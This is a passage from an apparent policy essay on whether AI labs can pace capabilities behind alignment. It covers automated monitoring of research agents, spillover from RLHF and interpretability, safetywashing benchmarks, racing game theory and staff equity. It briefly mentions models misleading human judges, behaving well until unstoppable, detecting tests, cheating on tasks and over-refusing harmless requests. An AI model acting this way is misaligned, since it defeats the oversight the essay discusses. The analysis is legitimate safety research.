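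The people who remain may also see less of what they are supposed to control. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. Automated monitors check the agents' actions, and one of these systems flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review. People receive about 50 of the most serious cases. Researchers willing to stop a dangerous project can do so only if the monitors or their own checks reveal it.

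Automation could also widen or narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Epoch AI expects companies with more computing power to gain more from automation, because they can run more AI researchers. If the leaders all stopped, it would then take followers longer to catch up. Followers could narrow the gap by using the leaders' released models for their own research.

Nobody knows yet whether automation will help capabilities more than safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call for companies to track this directly, since standard tests of AI models may be a poor measure of how the models change real research. One measure they propose is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. A rising share would suggest that companies were coming to need chips more than staff, which would be a warning for anyone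 relying on researchers to hold capabilities back by refusing to work on them.

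## Whether capabilities work can be told apart from alignment work

Companies can track whether automation helps capabilities more than safety only if they can tell the two kinds of work apart. A rule that holds capabilities back until alignment catches up depends on the same distinction. Many projects belong to both categories because of capability spillover, in which alignment work also improves capabilities as a side effect.

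### What counts as a spillover

Suppose researchers find a way to stop a chatbot from confidently stating falsehoods. The fix adds no knowledge to the model, but hospitals that would have avoided it may now buy it, and the developer can spend the money on a larger model. One reason *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives for capabilities researchers to take up alignment is that alignment work can make a product ready to launch.

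Whether this is a spillover depends on what counts as a capability. Paul Christiano and another alignment researcher argued about this online soon after ChatGPT came out. Christiano pointed out that unreliable behaviour keeps AI out of many products, so work that makes models more robust or honest in practice will make them more valuable. The other researcher counted only general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning, which help with almost any task. By this definition, training an image classifier to resist pictures designed to fool it has no spillover, because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

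The narrower definition can also divide one project into capabilities work and safety work. Making a model truthful, for example, involves accuracy (its beliefs are correct), calibration (its confidence matches how often it is right), and honesty (it reports what it believes). The researcher treated accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety.

This definition is easier to measure but leaves out the effect of money. The researcher accepted that safer systems sell better and that this could bring dangerous AI closer, but thought the effect was very small. In the best-known case of spillover, people disagree mostly about the effect of money.

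### Learning from human feedback

To train a model on people's choices between pairs of its answers, developers first train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring answers. In the usual version, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model towards answers with high scores. People judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest.

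Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought that in the simplest plausible plans for alignment, people judge a model's actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble, because people can't always foresee an action's consequences and a model might behave well only until nobody could stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to took no interest in these remedies because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

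The first project went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models did not go well, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a language model project in 2019. Christiano then led a follow-up that seemed good enough for real products, and some of the team began to put it into production. So the people who took the method from theory to near-production were mostly alignment researchers.

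OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with human feedback and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. One critic replied to Christiano that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback.

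Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He believed OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations. He cited comparisons of two OpenAI models in which the one trained with human feedback was only modestly better than the one trained on examples.

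A few weeks later the critic found a counterexample in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for abusing its users. Sydney had apparently been trained on examples but not on human feedback, and the critic called the result commercially unviable. But the critic was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself far more than other models trained without human feedback, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly.

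The two sides came closer to agreement when they estimated the size of the harm. The critic guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2 to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up powerful AI by a few days.

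All of these are guesses, but even the highest is under four months, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The critic worries more about Google and Microsoft joining the race, an effect that is harder to measure in weeks. Both seemed less careful than the companies then in the lead, and their involvement may make the race harder to regulate.

The benefit is just as hard to measure. Christiano thinks researchers learn more about the method's flaws by building it than by trying to predict them, and that the method produces realistic cases of models misleading the people who judge them. Opponents fear the method removes the visible faults first and gives developers false confidence about the rest. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study those faults.

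### Interpretability

Soares worries that interpretability will speed up capabilities before it does much for safety, because someone who can see why a model fails at a task has a better chance of making it succeed. This applies whether the task is refusing to help a criminal or writing faster code.

By early 2023 there were few examples of interpretability research improving language models. One participant in the argument over spillover pointed to H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Its designers used a pattern-copying task from interpretability research to identify what an alternative to the Transformer was missing. But Christiano's opponent could not name any leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability. Another researcher knew of only two papers that had used it to improve language models, both from the same laboratory.

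Researchers have mostly improved models by trying modifications and keeping what works. Each trial costs more on a larger model, so as models grow, it might become cheaper to understand a model before modifying it. The routine Anthropic describes, of enlarging models and repairing them, still sounds more like trial and error. Interpretability could help with the repairs, but Anthropic's account doesn't measure how much it does.

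One proposal is to judge an interpretability project by whether it gives people more control over a model. A project that only shows more clearly how the model works would count as dangerous, since a company could use that knowledge to make the model more efficient. A project that also lets people steer the model would count as safer. But steering is also very useful to anyone building a product. One commenter on Soares's post argued that any effective alignment method is a powerful capability almost by definition, because people can do more with a system they can direct precisely.

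Some alignment researchers want to make AI systems better at philosophy, or at questions without a checkable answer, in the hope that these systems could do alignment research. One opponent replies that the lack of these skills also limits AI in capabilities research, and that training a model in one skill usually improves others. Models trained on logic puzzles have improved at mathematics, and chain-of-thought prompting looked harmless before it led to today's reasoning models. The opponent also considers the plan's supporters inconsistent for saying both that companies neglect these skills and progress would be easy, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements.

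### Whether safety scores measure safety

A reviewer who can't classify a project by its subject might look at its results instead, such as whether a method raises a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property. A higher score doesn't show that the method is alignment work if more capable models score higher anyway.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation,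 and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 0.33 |
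| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated text meant to unlock harmful answers | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are capability tests. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this group. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety. A company can do this with such a benchmark just by training a larger model.

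A benchmark can mix capabilities with alignment, as two measures of calibration show. The Brier score, on which lower is better, is roughly the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If a model is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero and the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If another model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, its calibration error is also zero, but the second term is 0.09. The Brier score makes the second model look much safer, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with accuracy in language models was about 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

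These correlations show that more capable models get better safety scores, so a rising safety score is weak evidence that a company's alignment work is keeping up. They don't measure spillover, which is when safety work makes models more capable.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the choice of test matters a great deal. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more closely with capability than with one another. In one widely reported test of bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlated more closely with scores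 on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Performance on tests of refusing harmful requests was separate from capability, but the models that refused most also tended to refuse harmless requests.

Whether a safety benchmark measures something distinct from capability can depend on how testers calculate the score. R-Judge asks models to say whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between R-Judge's main score and a test of general knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that models correctly labelled safe. A program that labelled everything unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score. Wang and colleagues also warn against small samples, since the second correlation had been 0.85 with nine models.

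Tests of how models behave tend to be less closely tied to capability than tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to harmful actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on a popular leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of the leaderboard but among the worst on safety. Ren and colleagues caution, however, against relying on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without checking each test.

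It is also unclear whether safety is one property or several. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models which did well on one kind of alignment tended to do well on the others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three separate abilities fit the results of 134 models on eight benchmarks much better than one did. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since a single AI model judged all of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks resemble each other more when an AI model does the scoring, whatever they are meant to test. If safety is several properties, a rule can't use one safety score to decide whether alignment has caught up.

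### How much spillover matters on average

If spillovers are usually tiny, reviewers may not need to sort projects at all. In the same exchange about spillover, Christiano roughly estimated that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, a 1% speed-up is about five weeks.

He guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much of the pace depends on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed anything up, so they should add less. For their effect to stay under 1%, the average safety researcher has to contribute less than a third as much to capabilities as an extra capabilities researcher would. That is plausible for someone who studies theory, but less so for someone who makes a company's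 chatbot follow instructions.

Christiano therefore objects to choosing projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities, as the publication rule described earlier does. He would subtract the harm from the benefit instead. If a project adds *S* units of safety and *C* units of capabilities, and each unit of capabilities does as much harm as *X* units of safety do good, the project's value is *S* − *XC*. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities is worth 10 − *X*, and one with 1 unit of safety and no capabilities is worth 1. The first is better if *X* is below 9, although the second has the better ratio. People who think AGI would probably be fatal may put *X* far above 9, so the formula doesn't settle the argument.

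One reply was that averages miss the rare ideas that matter most. On this view, people who worry about AI are unusually able to picture what AGI would involve, so they come up with more original designs, and human feedback is the leading example. Suppose one safety project in a thousand brings AGI forward by three months and the others have no effect. The average project then brings AGI forward by about two hours, but a reviewer who approves every project because the average is harmless will also approve the one that brings it forward by three months.

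Christiano answered that clever ideas have mattered less than willingness to spend money on larger models. He thinks people concerned about safety sped up AI progress mainly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that they did this deliberately. If so, their largest effect came from well-intentioned capabilities work, and a reviewer who looked only for side effects of alignment projects would have missed it.

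### Tests for a single project

A reviewer can test whether a method makes a model safer without making it more capable by applying the method to one model and comparing its scores on safety and general ability before and after. Because the model stays the same, a company can't pass by training a larger one. But the test misses commercial effects. Christiano thinks human feedback mainly made models more useful and did little for the capabilities that make AI dangerous, so by his account human feedback might well have passed. Researchers may also stop applying the test. Ren and colleagues describe how early work on image recognition used safety measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers drifted back to measures that didn't.

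It also helps to ask who would use the result first. Safety testers would be the main users of a method that makes a model less likely to notice it is being tested. A method that stops AI agents from cheating on their tasks is also useful for safety, but a company could immediately use it to get more work out of its research agents. Asking this works best for results that only one group wants. The answer is misleading when the first users pass the method on, as OpenAI's alignment researchers did with human feedback. At a frontier company, the next user may be a colleague on the same team.

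The hardest thing to judge is whether somebody else would soon find the method. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, and researchers have a reason to choose the answer that suits them. Christiano's critic recalled people defending work on human feedback by saying both that others would do it anyway and that it mattered because others probably wouldn't.

Both can't be true to the same degree. If rivals would soon have done the work, alignment researchers gain as little time from it as capabilities researchers do. The reviewer then has to ask what alignment researchers would do with the head start. Christiano wanted to use it to move on to harder problems, including how to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He later admitted that such methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited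 for others to develop human feedback and worked on something else in the meantime.

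## What competition does to people who want to hold back

Researchers may agree that a project would mainly advance capabilities and still go ahead, because they expect that a rival would otherwise do it first. Simple mathematical models help explain why careful people do this and what would have to change for them to stop.

### Two companies that meet again and again

Some made-up numbers show how the prisoner's dilemma described earlier works. Suppose two companies decide every few months whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains on the other and both take more risk. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a company a higher payoff whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although both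 would have preferred 3.

The companies can escape it if they expect to meet again. Suppose each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to this one. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Racing first is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good if *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, which means the company cares about the next round at least half as much as this one.

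If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, the cheating company collects 5 in each of them before the other company responds. The agreement then holds only if *w*³ is at least 0.5, so *w* has to be about 0.79 or more. Inspections that catch cheating sooner would therefore let less patient companies keep an agreement.

A race with a final winner makes restraint harder still, because there may be no next round in which to punish a cheat. Suppose a company gives the next round a weight of 0.95 but thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will have won by then. The effective weight is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is too low to sustain restraint if cheating stays hidden for three rounds. A company that races while the other holds back may also become more likely to win, which raises its payoff above 5. If both companies know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. That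 removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

AI development may not have a finish line, however. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may just be racing to stay ahead, and that the company in second place can save money by copying the leader's research. They add that very rapid progress would make the competition more like a single-round game, which is a bad sign for cooperation if AI is now speeding up AI research.

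Their main proposal is to change the payoffs. In the original game, trust doesn't help if the companies meet only once. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always more. But suppose fines, lawsuits and lost customers reduce the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 2. Racing is then worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and holding back is better if *p* is above 0.5. If the payoff from joint racing also falls from 1 to 0.5, *p* only has to be above a third. Raising the payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 instead would have the same effect.

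Askell and colleagues suggest several ways to bring this about. Companies can correct rivals' false beliefs about them, do safety research together, let outsiders see more of their work, and support rewards for safety and penalties for neglecting it. They can also open up gradually, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step. Being first is valuable in the drug industry too, but Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive.

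In their paper, though, a company that cooperates only has to maintain an acceptable level of safety work and can still compete over everything else. Pacing requires companies to give up some of the capabilities they are competing for, so it would probably take a larger change in the payoffs.

### One optimist is enough

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly said a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

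*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem in Conjecture's example of ten groups judging a dangerous project, where any one of them could go ahead alone. If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5%, this probability is 23% for five actors and 64% for 20.

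Everyone in this model wants what is best for the world, and the problem arises because they make different mistakes, so changing the payoffs wouldn't fix it. The formula assumes that these mistakes are independent, but frontier companies read many of the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they will often be wrong about the same things. If 20 companies always made the same mistake, the chance of anyone going ahead would be only 5%, but if one did, they all would.

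Bostrom and colleagues offer three remedies:

- **Talk first.** The actors share their evidence and reasoning, which may persuade the optimist. But the evidence may itself be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after they have all seen it.
- **Discount your own estimate.** The winner of an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. A developer who wants to go ahead should likewise ask why everyone else has held back. In one example, project values and errors of judgement both have a standard deviation of 1. An actor on its own should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but with four actors each should wait for an estimate of at least 1.
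- **Defer to the group.** The actors follow a law, a custom or a majority vote, and those who lose the vote can go on thinking that the others are wrong. If a real vote is impossible, each can guess how it would have gone.

The second remedy is the only one a company could apply without talking to its rivals or knowing what they think. But it relies the most on human judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

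If a pause needs every developer's consent, a single refusal can block it. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to join, there is a 64% chance that at least one refuses. A pause that can start without unanimous consent is easier to arrange, but any developer who stays out can go ahead alone.

Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to the study would presumably have voted against leaking it. An AI researcher who wants to expose a dangerous project could be in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote, real or imagined, could include outsiders, who might well have supported Ellsberg. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember the mavericks who turned out to be right than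 the ones who did harm.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be while racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winning team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

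A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick.

With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

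| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because cutting corners on safety hurts a team only if it wins. With two equal teams, each has a one-in-two chance of winning, so it has a good reason to make sure its AI is safe. With five, each has only a one-in-five chance, and a small advantage over the others is worth more to it than the added risk.

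Information adds danger because it lets a team see when cutting corners will help. When every team knows every other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a very hostile rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. Halving the hostility raises this leader's safety level to 0.6, and it lowers the bottom figure for two teams from 42% to 23%.

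Both results have exceptions. More teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams know both capabilities, 78% when each knows only its own, and 50% when they know neither.

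These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *µ* and *e*, and the model assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything. But they give a reason to question OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures, which a rival could use to see exactly how close it is. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open because trust depends on evidence. A company could partly follow both pieces of advice by showing outsiders its safeguards while keeping quiet about how good its next model is. But an agreement to limit capabilities needs both kinds of information, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

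### Pay in shares

The models treat a company as a single decision-maker, but the people inside it have their own money at stake. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and they opened at $111.50 when trading began on 19 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026).

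Staff have gained a lot from this. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) cites the company's filing, which shows that people with options to buy Anthropic shares had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September and could buy at an average price of $2.91 a share. Someone with options on 100,000 shares at that average price would have gained about $8 million at $83 a share, and would lose $830,000 if the share price fell by 10%. Before the listing, the research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees might each have vested shares worth at least $1 million, but Reuters couldn't verify this.

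About $73 billion of the gains had vested, meaning the holders had already earned the right to use those options. They had to stay longer to earn the other $46 billion. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

The seven founders have far more at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports Forbes's estimate that each was worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. They include Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. So some of the people best able to judge whether alignment is keeping up also have the most to lose if a slowdown hurts the company.

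OpenAI is still private, but its staff can sometimes sell shares. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reports that current and former employees sold about $7 billion worth in August 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised money at the $1.25 trillion valuation in November, after first seeking $1.4 trillion. The valuation rose by almost half in about three months.

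A slowdown could reduce these fortunes, because the companies' income depends on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes even if business is bad. The people who have to meet those payments may find a delay much harder to accept than researchers do.

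Outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to go faster, because the founders keep just over half the votes (Goel, *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for that reason. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. The founders have the votes to keep that promise if they are willing to bear the cost.

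Owning shares can also make people more careful, since a disaster could make the shares worthless. And an employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign. The filing shows how much people have at stake, but not whether that makes them more or less careful.

### Judgement and status

People can misjudge a question in their own favour without noticing. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over the same lawsuit. When participants knew which side they would take before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Bargaining is very different from judging an AI model, but an AI researcher also knows which answer would suit their employer before looking at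 the test results.

Safety decisions are very open to this kind of bias, because when the evidence is unclear, someone who wants to go ahead can usually find a respectable reason. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic also said that the returns on safety work are unclear, and that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

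The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* points to Anthropic's view that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer. This view suits Anthropic's business. It may still be true, and there are good arguments for it, including the value of studying capable models. But outsiders should give the company's confidence in it less weight than they would give the same confidence from someone with nothing to gain.

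Status may distort judgement in a similar way, though the evidence is thinner. Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists win honours and prizes for being original and being first, and think this may have weakened science's old bias against acting alone. A researcher who decides against an experiment usually gets no recognition for it. Colleagues could change that by praising people who hold back, one of the social incentives that Askell and colleagues suggest.

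### The thought that somebody else would do it

Someone who is uneasy about their work can tell themselves that a replacement would do it just as well, which is partly true. Suppose an engineer leaves, and the company takes three months to find a replacement who is 90% as productive. Over two years, the company loses three months of work plus a tenth of the remaining 21 months. That comes to about five months, or a fifth of what the engineer would have done.

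The loss to the industry may be larger than the loss to the company. If the replacement comes from another AI company, that company then has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third company, and so on. The industry is one engineer short until somebody new learns to do this kind of work.

Employers don't believe they could replace the most sought-after researchers with people who would do just as well. Meta offered nine-figure pay packages to try to hire people from OpenAI and other leading developers, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*. But these offers went to a few stars, so they are little evidence of how replaceable a typical engineer is.

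The excuse that one person's leaving would change very little also fails when many people use it. A thousand researchers may each be right about their own case, but if they all left together, they would take away a large part of the world's experience in building frontier models. Each of them faces a version of the prisoner's dilemma, because leaving would mean giving up a great deal of money for an effect that depends mostly on whether the others leave too.

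### Who leaves and who stays

Researchers who worry most about a company's direction have the strongest reason to leave it. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would vote to delay a training run. If 20 of those 40 resign and the company replaces them with people who see no danger, only 20 of the 100 would now vote for the delay, even though the case for it is as good as before.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the same distortion among groups that could carry out a risky project. A vote limited to those able to go ahead leaves out anyone who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among frontier companies would similarly leave out researchers who refused to join one.

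Anthropic's history shows that departures can also create competitors. Its founders left OpenAI because they worried it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the two companies have been close rivals ever since. *Racing to the Precipice* models an AI race in which an extra team usually raises the risk. Amodei would reply that a careful competitor improves how the others behave. The model leaves out this effect because its teams influence one another only by racing.

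Rapid hiring can change a company even if nobody leaves. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times. At least four fifths of the later staff had therefore been there for less than two years. Many may have joined because they care about safety, but the shares must have attracted many others. Still, the statement that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed in July shows that many concerned people have stayed.

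### What pushes companies towards caution

#### Staff who are hard to replace

A researcher whom several companies want to hire can ask for more than money. They could, for example, accept a new job only if the company has a certain safety policy, or refuse to work on a particular training run. OpenAI has an interest in keeping such people happy. Reporter.gr describes OpenAI's share sales partly as a way to keep staff when rivals make better offers.

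Researchers' power to slow a company by threatening to leave is limited because most of their other job offers come from companies that are racing too. A researcher who moves from one frontier company to another slows the first and speeds up the second. The threat works best when several hard-to-replace people make it together and ask for the same thing. It will work less well if AI systems take over more of the research.

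#### Liability

The risk of lawsuits makes racing alone less profitable, because the company that cuts corners has to pay for the damage. This deterrent should work reasonably well for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. Askell and colleagues expect it to work much less well for harms that spread across society, because it is hard to show which company caused them.

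It also works badly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $15 billion. Spending $20 billion to remove the risk would be well worth it for society but a bad deal for the owners.

Insurance won't close this gap. An insurer can normally insist on precautions before covering a risk, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer did by requiring INPO membership. But *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

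#### Customers

Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that safety therefore helps Anthropic sell its products (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). Customers do have some power over the company. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). If a model damaged their systems, they could switch to another company.

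Customers of a company that holds back could leave for a more capable model. They see every day how well a model does their work, but they have no good way to check whether it might behave dangerously in unusual conditions. They also have little reason to pay for protecting people who never use it. For both reasons, Askell and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in safety. Pressure from customers will therefore probably do more to make models reliable than to delay them, and the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from its newest models suggests that customers want new models quickly.

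#### Fear after incidents

After the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. He criticized this as a chilling effect on research, but supporters of pacing would probably welcome the hesitation.

Unlike the other pressures, fear can affect every company at the same time. After a serious incident, each company can see that joint racing has become more dangerous and that its rivals have seen this too. In the first model, the payoff from joint racing falls and *p* rises, and both changes make it easier for companies to hold back together.

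But fear may not last. Linthicum expected Anthropic and the government to make up within 48 hours and repeat the dispute six weeks later. Fear also comes only after something has gone wrong. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting for failures is especially risky with more advanced systems, since some of their failures could be irreversible.

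## What happened when scientists restrained their own fields

Scientists in other fields have sometimes agreed to hold back their work before anything went wrong, because they feared where it might lead. Some of these agreements collapsed within weeks, while others lasted for years or became official rules.

### Nuclear fission: the appeal of 1939

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hit an atomic nucleus and made it release two neutrons, those could hit two more nuclei, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy. Szilárd knew of no nucleus that behaved like this, but he feared that somebody would find one and build a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it premature to act "until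 it will be too late to take any action".

Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, based on private papers and interviews, reports that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilárd's proposal. They thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says people at the time were perhaps right to see Szilárd as a kind of crank, because no experiment supported his idea.

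In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process physicists soon called fission. Szilárd, by then in New York, saw that uranium might be the nucleus he had been looking for. Whether it was depended on how many neutrons each fission released. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. The reaction can therefore lose up to half its neutrons if each fission releases two, and about 71% if each releases 3.5.

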